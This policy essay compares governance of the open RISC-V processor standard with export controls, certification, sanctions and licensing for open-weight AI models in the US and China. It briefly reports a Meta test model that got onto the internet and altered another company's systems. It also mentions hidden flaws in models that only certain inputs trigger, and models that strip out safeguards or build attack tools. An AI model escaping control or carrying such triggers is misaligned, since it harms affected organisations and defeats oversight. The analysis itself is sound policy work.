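Google could discipline phone makers because it owned apps they needed. Nobody has similar leverage over the companies that use RISC-V, an open standard for processors. It began at an American university, and Nvidia and Huawei both now use it. A Swiss non-profit, RISC-V International, maintains the standard, and its board includes companies from rival countries. Since 2023, American lawmakers have been looking for ways to stop China from benefiting from RISC-V, but they face much the same difficulty as anyone who wants to attach conditions to a published AI model.

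### The specification, the design and the chip

A processor's instruction set is the full list of simple commands it can carry out, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A program prepared for one instruction set will not run directly on a processor built for another, so chipmakers and software companies need to use the same one. The most common in computers and phones are x86, which Intel and AMD control, and Arm, which the British company of that name licenses for a fee.

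Krste Asanović and two graduate students at Berkeley started RISC-V in 2010. They published a specification, a document that defines each instruction. Engineers still have to design circuits that carry out the instructions, and a factory has to make the chip.

| Layer | What it is | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The definition of each instruction | Nobody, once it is public |
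| Design | A plan for circuits that carry out the instructions | The company that drew it up, unless it publishes the plan |
| Chip | A finished processor | The factory, and any government with power over the factory or its tools |

Anyone may build a processor from the RISC-V specification without paying a fee, and may keep the design secret. According to RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V*, the Berkeley researchers filed no patents on it, and the specification effectively entered the public domain when they published it. Designs usually cost money, though, and because checking that a new one works takes so much effort, many companies prefer to buy a tested one from a supplier such as SiFive, which Asanović and his students founded.

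### What RISC-V International still decides

RISC-V International decides what goes into the standard, which keeps growing. Groups of members draft new instructions, a Technical Steering Committee votes on them, and the board gives final approval, or ratification. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*, the committee voted 18 to 0 in October 2025 for instructions that help several processor cores use shared memory in the right order. The same month, a smaller group voted three to one to reject a proposal for handling interrupts and sent it back to its authors.

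Chipmakers don't have to adopt what the members ratify. The specification lets companies add their own instructions. A company can also depart from the specification altogether, but then it can't call the result RISC-V. RISC-V International's *Brand Guidelines* allow only member organisations to use the name on commercial products.

Software gives companies a stronger reason to conform. At the end of 2024, RISC-V International ratified a profile called RVA23, a list of features that a processor should have to run operating systems such as Linux. Nvidia then announced that it would bring CUDA, the software for programming its AI chips, to RISC-V. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026) quotes the Nvidia executive Frans Sijstermans as saying, "We wouldn't have considered this without RVA23." Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, now prepares its RISC-V software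 only for chips that fit the profile. A chipmaker can lawfully ignore RVA23, but it will have to do without that software or adapt it at its own expense.

RISC-V International's members come in roughly equal thirds from Asia, the Americas and Europe, according to Moore (2026). The American senator Warner (2025) says Chinese companies make up nearly half the board, and he objects especially to Huawei and the chip designer Phytium, both on the US Entity List. Chinese members hold a smaller share of the technical votes. About 12 of the technical steering committee's 30 voting members represent Chinese companies and institutes, alongside Google, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to the attendance record of the *2025-11-12 TSC Overflow Meeting* (RISC-V International, 2025). That is a large bloc, but it can't ratify anything without support from non-Chinese members.

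### Why it moved to Switzerland

The organisation began in 2015 as the RISC-V Foundation, a US-based non-profit. In December 2018, its leaders first mentioned moving abroad. eeNews Europe's *RISC-V Foundation will move to Switzerland* reported that it had more than 325 paying members by late 2019, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei. Washington had already cut Huawei off from American suppliers by then.

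Calista Redmond, then chief executive of the RISC-V Foundation, told Reuters that the foundation had faced no restrictions but that members were worried about "possible geopolitical disruption". In the interview, which SemiWiki reproduced, she said the board had unanimously approved the move to Switzerland, but she would not name the members who had asked for it. The new association was formed there in March 2020.

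The move changed less in law than the publicity suggested. The US government can no longer treat the organisation as an American corporation and order it, for example, to expel a member. But American engineers and companies must still obey American law, as must anyone abroad who handles controlled American technology. The specification was already exempt from export controls under the exclusion for published information, and the move did not change that. RISC-V International concedes that the move "does not circumvent any existing restrictions" and presents it as a way to reduce uncertainty.

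Members got reassurance, which is useful because a chip takes years to develop and a company has to guess what the US government will do in that time. A Swiss foundation that managed an open model could reassure foreign users in the same way. But it could not protect American or Chinese developers who contributed to the model from their own governments' orders, and neither it nor the developers could recall the weights.

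### The proposal to license American participation

On 2 November 2023 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo with Senator Marco Rubio and fourteen other lawmakers. They wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with China on RISC-V, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *China hawks call for controls on open source chip design*. Their *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023) explains that they saw Western companies' dominance of chip design as a chokepoint that an open standard could help China escape. Washington can stop a company from licensing Arm or x86 to a Chinese customer, but RISC-V requires no such licence.

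The Commerce Department answered in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and whether it had suitable powers to address them. It also warned that it would have to avoid harming American companies in international groups working on RISC-V, according to Digital Watch's *US is assessing national security threats from China's adoption of RISC-V*.

Seventeen months later Warner was still urging the department to act. He suggested using its rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. The rule would apply when American companies contribute to open projects that companies on the Entity List help to govern. But Warner acknowledged that the department has long read its regulations as not covering most open-source technology. The rule would therefore mainly cover what engineers share privately, such as unpublished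 drafts or explanations in closed meetings. RISC-V's members do much of their drafting on GitHub, a public website for code, and could put more of their work outside the rule by publishing it sooner.

### Would a restriction work?

In *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, the hardware engineer bunnie wrote to the White House and Congress that restrictions would only reduce American participation and strengthen Arm's hold on the market for small embedded processors. Chinese companies already have the specification, and the US can't take it back through licence rules. If Qualcomm and Nvidia withdrew from the committees, the remaining members would write the next version.

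The lawmakers have a better case on unfinished instructions. RISC-V's members are still working out standard instructions for matrix multiplication, the calculation that takes up most of an AI model's running time. American engineers bring experience to that work, so keeping them away might slow it down. But the delay would also hurt American chipmakers, and every Chinese company could use the instructions once the members ratified them.

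A similar Commerce Department rule backfired. After the department listed Huawei in 2019, some American companies were unsure what they could lawfully say in standards meetings that Huawei attended, so they held back. In June 2020 the department issued a rule allowing them to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work.

Chinese companies also seem able to carry on alone, at least in designing chips. In March 2025 eight Chinese government bodies were drafting the first national guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips (Pan and Goh, 2025, *China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide*). Notebookcheck's *China to encourage local use of open-source RISC-V chips* reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences has been developing an open-source processor, XiangShan, since 2019. In January 2026 RISC-V International's engineers were watching for two RVA23 products,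 the K3 chip from China's SpacemiT and Ascalon from the North American company Tenstorrent. The Chinese company StarFive has since launched a design for servers, according to Design & Reuse's *StarFive Launches Server-Class RISC-V IP*.

On balance, the objection to the licence proposal is convincing, but the United States would keep only narrow influence by staying. A committee seat gives Qualcomm a vote on technical matters such as how a processor multiplies matrices, but no member can decide whether the processor is used in household appliances or weapons.

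### Controls on design software and factories

American policy has focused more on the later stages of chip development, where suppliers can still withhold access. The RISC-V specification is free to read, but engineers can hardly lay out billions of transistors without chip-design software. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told the main suppliers of that software that they needed licences to sell to China, and in July it lifted the requirement as part of a trade truce.

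Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre processor if it comes from a designer that Washington has not approved, and the new rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. The presumption applies whether the chip uses RISC-V or Arm, and none of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists concerns work on instruction sets.

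It is harder for governments to leave model weights alone and control only what comes after them, as they can with RISC-V, because weights are much closer to a finished product than an instruction set is. A company that downloads the RISC-V specification must spend years designing a processor and pay a factory to make it, which gives a government plenty of chances to step in. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 needs only servers, owned or rented, to run it.

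Controlling hardware is also a blunt way to pursue safety. It can limit how much computing power a Chinese company gets, but it doesn't stop a permitted customer from running a model whose safeguards have been removed, because the model runs on the same chips either way.

### What a RISC-V certificate would prove

RISC-V International offers compatibility tests and is building a fuller certification programme. Like Android's conformance tests, both concern whether software will run. Baum and Dockser's *Architectural Compatibility Test* calls the existing tests "a minimal filter" that helps show that a chipmaker has understood the specification. A chip that passes them all could still be unsafe to use in a car's brakes.

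Carmakers rely on a separate standard for that, ISO 26262, which covers the safety of vehicle electronics. The Taiwanese company Andes obtained certificates under it for one of its RISC-V designs, including one for ASIL-D, the strictest level, according to Design & Reuse's *Andes Technology's D23-SE RISC-V Processor*. Andes had a commercial motive, since a supplier without the certificate would struggle to sell chips for brakes or steering. Customers insist on it partly because they would have to answer for an accident.

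### Could a neutral body certify open models?

A non-profit with members from China, the United States and elsewhere could test a model before release and let the developer display a mark if it passed. The non-profit could identify the certified file by its digital fingerprint, which changes if the weights change even slightly. A fine-tuned version would therefore be uncertified until whoever made it paid for a new test. The non-profit could also certify hosts. Customers would learn more about safety from that, because hosts decide whether to screen requests.

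Such a body could enforce its mark fairly well. Companies that display it are easy to find, most countries' courts protect trademarks, and testers could buy access to a host's service and check it without warning. But like a certificate from Moonshot, the mark would matter only if customers insisted on it, and they have less reason to insist than chip customers do. A processor that departs from RVA23 may fail to run Ubuntu, but a model would work just as well without a safety certificate.

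Governments could create the missing demand by buying only certified models, or only from certified hosts. RISC-V International hopes to benefit from such rules. In September 2025 it won a ballot that lets it submit its specification to ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. Phil Wennblom, who chairs their joint committee on information technology, says countries often base their national standards on international ones, which he calls "a significant tailwind when it comes to market access" (Gallo, 2025, *RISC-V Takes First Step Toward International Standardization*). RISC-V's chairman, Lu Dai, expects international standard status to help in public procurement too. A model developer that wanted to sell to ministries in thirty countries might well accept one shared safety test to avoid a different test in each country.

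Agreeing on the test would be harder for AI models than for chips. Engineers from Huawei and Qualcomm want the same result when a processor adds two numbers, but Chinese regulators expect a model to refuse political questions that an American developer would want it to answer. The members would probably have to limit the test to a few dangers that every government fears, such as help with biological weapons.

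The members would also have to keep some of the safety questions secret. RISC-V International can publish its tests because a chipmaker that studies them to pass ends up with a more compatible chip. But a developer that trained a model on published safety questions might teach it to refuse those and little else. The members would therefore have to trust whoever held the secret questions. If those questions contained sensitive weapons knowledge, an American expert might need an export licence to discuss them with a Chinese colleague, even at a meeting in Geneva.

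The most practical obstacle may be that certification is slow. In November 2025, RISC-V International planned to open RVA23 certification to the public by October 2026, almost two years after ratifying the profile. In August 2026, its website still listed the programme as upcoming. Interest in a new open model fades within weeks, so a certificate that took even two months would arrive after most adopters had chosen a model.

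## Can a developer's own government set conditions before release?

A developer's own government can make it wait for a test result before release, which a voluntary certifier cannot do. Before publication, every copy of a model is on machines that the developer controls or has chosen. All four conditions for enforcement hold at that point: the government knows who must comply, its courts have power over the company, nobody can publish weights in secret, and refusing permission keeps the model from spreading. A day after publication, copies may be in fifty countries, and no single government has power over all of them.

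Most of the strongest open models come from the United States and China, and both countries have written export rules that cover AI models. The American rules exclude published weights. A Chinese draft from October 2026 would cover new open releases but grant them licences automatically.

### The American rule on closed weights

The Biden administration issued the first American export rule on model weights in January 2025, a week before it left office. The Commerce Department based the rule on the 2018 export control statute. The rule applied only to certain advanced closed models, according to *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation by the Chinese research institute 赛迪智库. The rule's threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, more than twice what Meta had used for its largest published model at the time.

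Published weights of any size needed no licence, because Commerce judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a hostile government had no reason to steal a model weaker than one it could download. Any strong open release, including a Chinese one, could therefore have exempted some closed American models from control.

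Licensing depended mainly on who would receive the weights, and a company did not have to show that the model was safe. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored them on 1 July.

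The order's legal basis was doubtful. An export normally means sending something abroad or releasing it to a foreigner at home, which is known as a deemed export. Anthropic's customers exchanged text with its servers, and the weights never moved. The Commerce Department had earlier said that renting computing power to someone abroad is not in itself an export. Anthropic complied anyway, and the order worked because the company held every copy of the weights.

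Commerce would find it harder to use the same power against a developer about to publish its model's weights, because the developer could argue that it needs no licence under the exclusion for published material. On paper, Anthropic could have put its models beyond the export rules by publishing the weights, though the government would surely have looked for another way to stop it.

Commerce could close this gap by changing its regulations, as it did for encryption. It made another exception in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool make a gun. Those files are a closer match for a dangerous model than encryption, because the government worries about what a stranger could do with the download.

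### The review that leaves out open models

The June 2026 executive order on AI called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. Little is public about how the review works, but *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says that it apparently excludes open-weight models.

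MacCarthy traces open models' exemption from safety review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. The campaign opposed those restrictions, and MacCarthy thinks it went too far by also winning the exemption.

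During a security test in 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the exemption is as broad as it seems, publishing the weights would take version 1.2 out of the review, which is odd because Meta could never withdraw it.

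A review before release can test an open model with its refusals already removed. If that version gives real help with a biological weapon, the developer can still filter the training data and train again, or keep the weights private, but neither option remains after release. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that review is pointless because users can strip out an open model's safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, which is true, but the developer of a closed model can still spot an abusive customer and close the account.

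MacCarthy also calls the review "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to take part risk export controls. That threat is weaker for developers of open models while the published exclusion stands, so adding open models to the review might achieve little unless Commerce also changed the exclusion.

### Would a licence for publishing weights survive in court?

An American developer could challenge a licensing rule under the First Amendment, but it would first have to persuade a court that weights are speech. Its best argument is that researchers study weights to find out how a model works, test other people's claims on the same file, and publish altered versions as part of their research. The government would reply that people can't read weights as they can read source code.

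A court might assume, without deciding, that weights are speech and ask whether the rule is justified, as Judge Richey did with Karn's diskette. If the rule targeted what a model can do rather than any opinion it expresses, the court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. As in Junger's case, the government would have to prove that the licence directly reduced a real harm, and the licence could not restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule about a model's political answers would face a much stricter standard.

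The result would then depend a lot on what people could already download. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that is no better at hacking than Kimi K3. Refusing a licence would protect almost nobody, since attackers already have K3. The government's case would be much stronger for a model much better at hacking than any open one, because even a short delay would help defenders.

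In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that judges will accept a restraint on publication when the possible harm is severe enough, and that the restraint loses its purpose once the information is public.

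In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let a group post the gun files while its lawsuit continued, because it thought the risk to national security outweighed the temporary loss of speech. The court did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

A court could strike down an otherwise reasonable licensing rule because of its procedure. The 2018 statute exempts export decisions from the usual law on judicial review, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. The *Bernstein* judges objected to a similar lack of review. A licence requirement for every model above a certain size would probably not survive a court challenge. A requirement would have a fair chance if it covered only models that exceed both a measured level of danger and anything already public, and if it included a 30-day deadline and a quick appeal to a judge.

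### What China's draft covers

China's commerce and science ministries published their draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The ministries' announcement, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), cites the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology as its legal basis.

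A large model's core technology needs a licence if it meets any one of three tests, according to the journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The tests cover different models. Training operations are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in its training data. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. For example, a hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about an eighth of the first threshold, so only its size or rank would bring it under the rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small for the second test,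 but one ranking places it in the top ten.

The rank test is hard to plan around. A company may not know a model's rank until it has finished training, and leaderboards rank models differently. The model may also drop out of the top ten a few weeks later. Rank reflects competition between companies more than danger, since the tenth-best model in 2028 may be far more capable than the best one today.

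Under the draft, a model of any size could face export controls because of its training data. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the category most sensitive for national security, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", one level below.

### Running a model of K3's size through the draft

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and easily passes the size test. The draft would still not cover it, because Moonshot published the weights in July and the ministries exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 reaches the same conclusion. K3's licence restricts large hosts, so a strict official could question whether the model counts as open source, but nothing suggests that the ministries intend to read the exclusion that narrowly.

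A future Kimi model of the same size would be a new export. The commerce ministry said in an official question-and-answer session that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The table applies the ministry's answers to Moonshot, assuming the model uses no core or important data.

| What Moonshot does with the new model | Treatment under the draft |
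|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, app or API | Not a technology export |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence or similar relief |
| Runs it on Moonshot's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar relief |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign cloud company to run | Ordinary licence |

The ministry describes the automatic licence as close to "report and export", so a company can export almost as soon as it files its papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) interprets the draft the same way, saying that past open releases fall outside the rules and future ones are entitled to automatic licences.

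Moonshot would have more trouble with private deals. If it wanted Amazon to have the next Kimi ready on release day, it might need an ordinary licence to send the weights early, but it would need no licence to send them once they were published. The draft therefore makes it easier to give a model to everyone than to one known company, although the known company is much easier to hold to safety terms.

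The American approach was almost the opposite. In June the US Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export, while the draft explicitly says that such use is not an export. Both governments still leave publishing the weights as the easiest way to make a model available, even though it is the only step that nobody can undo.

### Registration, and what DeepSeek and MiniMax obtained

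One part of the Chinese plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register online before exporting any technology on the draft list, including technology they license for use abroad. They report the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, and the technology's purpose and value. Each company decides whether its technology is on the list.

The form suits a sale between two companies, but a developer that publishes weights cannot name the recipients or their countries. The main items in the announcement do not include safety test results.

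A week later, English-language media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had passed through the system. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. The original post, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), came from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. It says only that the two companies had completed registration, then released technology openly and licensed it abroad. It doesn't name any models or mention an official who judged them safe. Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

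The report is therefore good evidence that Beijing wants companies to keep publishing, but it does little to show that anyone reviewed the models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using both companies' models.

Public comments closed on 15 November. If the ministries take as long as they did over the last revision, they would issue the final catalogue in October 2027. 商务部's *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022) set a comment deadline of 28 January 2023 for that revision, and the ministries issued the final catalogue almost eleven months later, on 21 December 2023. The law firm Han Kun found that they had narrowed several entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry (段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024), in *因时而变*). The temporary registration duty lasts until the new catalogue takes effect.

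If a company published without registering, the government could punish the company but not recall the weights. The threat of punishment may be enough to deter Chinese developers, because they have a lot to lose. Moonshot, for instance, plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027.

Moving abroad may not free a company from its home government's control. The Chinese start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and by August Manus had abandoned it.

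### Safety conditions or security conditions?

Webster notes that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, which makes Chinese statements on this subject easy to misread. Some of the commerce ministry's reasons are familiar to AI safety researchers. It wants to keep AI under human control, and it worries that criminals or other non-state groups could obtain systems that write malicious code on their own. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) cites Chinese experts who give a more usual reason for export controls, to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

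The rules for large models mostly serve the second aim. They cover a model's size and rank, where its data came from and who will receive it. Two future Kimi models of equal size would get the same automatic licence even if one had careful safeguards and the other had none.

Two other entries come closer to a safety rule because they concern dangerous abilities. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministry's explanation does not specify whether these entries cover only specialised tools or also general models with the same abilities. A broad reading might cover K3, which attempted offensive cyber tasks in the British and American test. An automatic licence could not exempt a model from the ban, because companies cannot get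 a licence to export banned technology. A narrow reading seems more likely, since a broad one might stop Chinese companies from publishing any strong coding model.

The American measures also set few requirements for how a model must behave. Only the voluntary review examines a model's risks before release, and it doesn't seem to cover open models.

### When might Beijing tighten the rules?

Two months before the draft, Webster expected officials to curb open releases only if the risks outweighed the economic and reputational benefits and could not be reduced any other way. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to such curbs, because Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor their posts, so an activist with a private model would still struggle to reach many people unnoticed.

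He worries more about cyberattacks on China. Anthropic used its Mythos model to find old, undiscovered flaws in widely used software, and at first gave access only to organisations it trusted. An equally capable open-weight Chinese model could help criminals attack Chinese banks or power companies. If it contributed to a disaster elsewhere, people might blame China, as many did over Covid.

Even then, Webster isn't sure Beijing would act. China already faces skilled foreign hackers, and an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might alarm leaders more, but they could respond by requiring filtered training data instead of banning open releases. They may also feel they have time, because Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months, so any new danger should appear in the United States first.

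Other evidence suggests that the exemptions will survive because open models are strategically valuable. Chinese officials put total downloads of the country's open models at more than 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The CCTV-linked account 玉渊谭天 argues that clear technical rules will give China more say in how the world governs AI. Companies also seem to have influenced the draft. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft left online access unrestricted and promised easy licences for open releases. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that the draft reflected many of the companies'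 concerns.

These two accounts are compatible. Strategic value explains why the licence is automatic today, and Webster's triggers describe what could make officials stop granting it automatically. The draft would make that change much easier, because Moonshot would already be filing papers before each large release and the ministries say they will keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it can stop open releases without doing so now.

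The exemptions will probably last as long as Chinese open models stay behind the American frontier and nobody traces a major disaster to one. They seem less likely to hold for the first Chinese model that matches Mythos at hacking. Beijing might tell the developer to keep that model private without changing the published rule.

### What it would take to add a safety condition

China could do this without a new law. The principles in the current catalogue, 商务部、科技部's *关于公布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2023), already allow the government to ban an export to protect human health or safety. The ministries could keep the quick licence for most models and require a test report before licensing those above the thresholds. 玉渊谭天 points out that research institutes and government departments can do the testing, because it takes far less computing power than training a model.

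The United States would need more legal work. It could add open models to the voluntary review now, but to impose a binding condition, Commerce would have to amend the published exclusion or Congress would have to pass a law, and the government would then have to defend the condition in court. A requirement to submit a model for testing and wait 30 days would be easier to defend than a power to refuse publication, but it would do less, since a developer could still publish after a bad result.

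In either country, testers would need full access to the weights and a limit to test against, such as how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen. The limit would have to be agreed in advance, because officials who want a national champion to succeed will be tempted to relax it after seeing the model's score.

Developers would object to the delay, especially if foreign rivals had no such duty, but they could still earn some income while they waited. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights. A government could let a company open its hosted service immediately and test the weights before they are published, while the company can still change the model or switch it off. The gap would probably be longer than Moonshot's.

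## What can other governments do about a model that anyone can download?

A government that had no say before a release can still act on people and companies within its borders. It can stop buying the model, forbid local hosts to sell access to it, or order a repository to take the file down. It can also withhold chips and other things the foreign developer needs for its next model. The United States has more of these tools than most governments, and it spent much of 2026 debating which to use on Chinese models.

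These tools protect a country's buyers better than they protect its crime victims. If Washington barred American companies from running K3, those companies would avoid any flaws hidden in the model, but a criminal abroad could still use K3 against an American hospital. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A South Korean ban on DeepSeek would hardly have stopped someone who was already committing a serious crime.

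### Emergency powers and their exemption for information

Most American sanctions rest on a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the law lets him freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to do business with them. In the summer of 2026, officials floated using the law to restrict dealings in Chinese models, as MacCarthy recounts in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

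The law does not let the president stop trade in information. Congress added this exemption in 1988 for things like books and films, and extended it to every format in 1994. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that the government could ban a download that involves no deal with the developer. According to Interconnected, he thinks the download might count as exempt information rather than as a service the government can control.

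A post on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the exemption resembles the export rules' exclusion for published information, since both protect free access to information. The exemption covers only existing material, so an American who downloads K3 has a better claim to it than one who pays Moonshot to build a custom version.

In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, largely because of this exemption. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. Congress could probably avoid the exemption for AI models too by passing a separate law, though that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

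The Supreme Court has also become stricter about IEEPA. In February 2026 it struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under the law. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, expects the decision to affect presidential power well beyond trade. The ruling may not help Moonshot's American partners much, because forbidding a transaction is a much more ordinary use of IEEPA than setting a tariff. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the court's recent decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

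### Can Treasury sanction a published file?

The closest precedent for sanctions on published code involves Tornado Cash, software that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily see who paid whom. It runs as smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, and in 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove the main ones. The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued.

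The users won on appeal in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. IEEPA lets the Treasury block foreigners' "property", but Judge Don Willett wrote for a unanimous panel that the unchangeable smart contracts were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury pointed to its own definition of property, which includes contracts and services of any kind. The court answered that people can own rights in those too, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025.

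K3's weights are like those programs in that Moonshot cannot withdraw them or stop a stranger from running them. But Moonshot itself has property, including bank accounts and claims to a share of hosts' revenue. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the ruling would not protect a network whose operators can shut people out or collect fees from it. Moonshot claims some power to shut people out through its licence. If copyright covers the weights, that claim is stronger, and so is the Treasury's argument that the weights are property it can block.

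The ruling binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It also leaves prosecutors largely free to pursue the people behind a piece of software, according to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC’s Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Amazon and Fireworks would have to end their agreements with it. A company that runs a private copy of K3 and has never dealt with Moonshot could probably keep using the model.

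### Commerce's power over technology from adversaries

The Commerce Department can block deals in information and communications technology with suppliers controlled by a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. The final procedures for this programme, known as ICTS, took effect in February 2025 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). The rules define a transaction broadly enough to include installing or using a product, so they could in principle apply to a company that runs K3 on its own servers. But the programme gets its authority from IEEPA, so a company could argue that the exemption for information applies here too.

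*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a Just Security article by former State Department official Remler, describes two ways Commerce has used the power that might suit AI models. In June 2024 the department banned the products of one company, the antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned certain Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars, whichever company supplied it.

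The Kaspersky ban stopped sales and updates, though customers could legally keep using the copies they had. Antivirus software without updates soon becomes useless against new threats, but a private copy of K3 would work as well after a ban as before it.

The usual reasons for such bans also apply poorly to a downloaded model. Harrell (2025), in *Managing the Risks of China’s Access to U.S. Data*, emphasises the data that Chinese products can send back to China and the damage a malicious update could do. Neither poses much risk to a company that runs K3 on its own machines.

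The model itself might still be unsafe. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This doesn't show that anyone planted the flaws deliberately. Deliberate flaws could be harder to find. An article in War on the Rocks warns that a flaw may appear only after a very specific input, so standard tests may miss it. For a ban to survive a challenge, Commerce would need this kind of evidence about particular models.

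### The Entity List and government purchasing

The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a foreign company but does not stop them from using its products. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and any American can still download its GLM models.

The listing hasn't stopped Zhipu from improving either. The House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open model in September 2026 and found it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The Chinese ministries still promised automatic licences for open releases in the draft export rules they published a few weeks after the test, so Beijing seems willing to tolerate considerable cyber risk.

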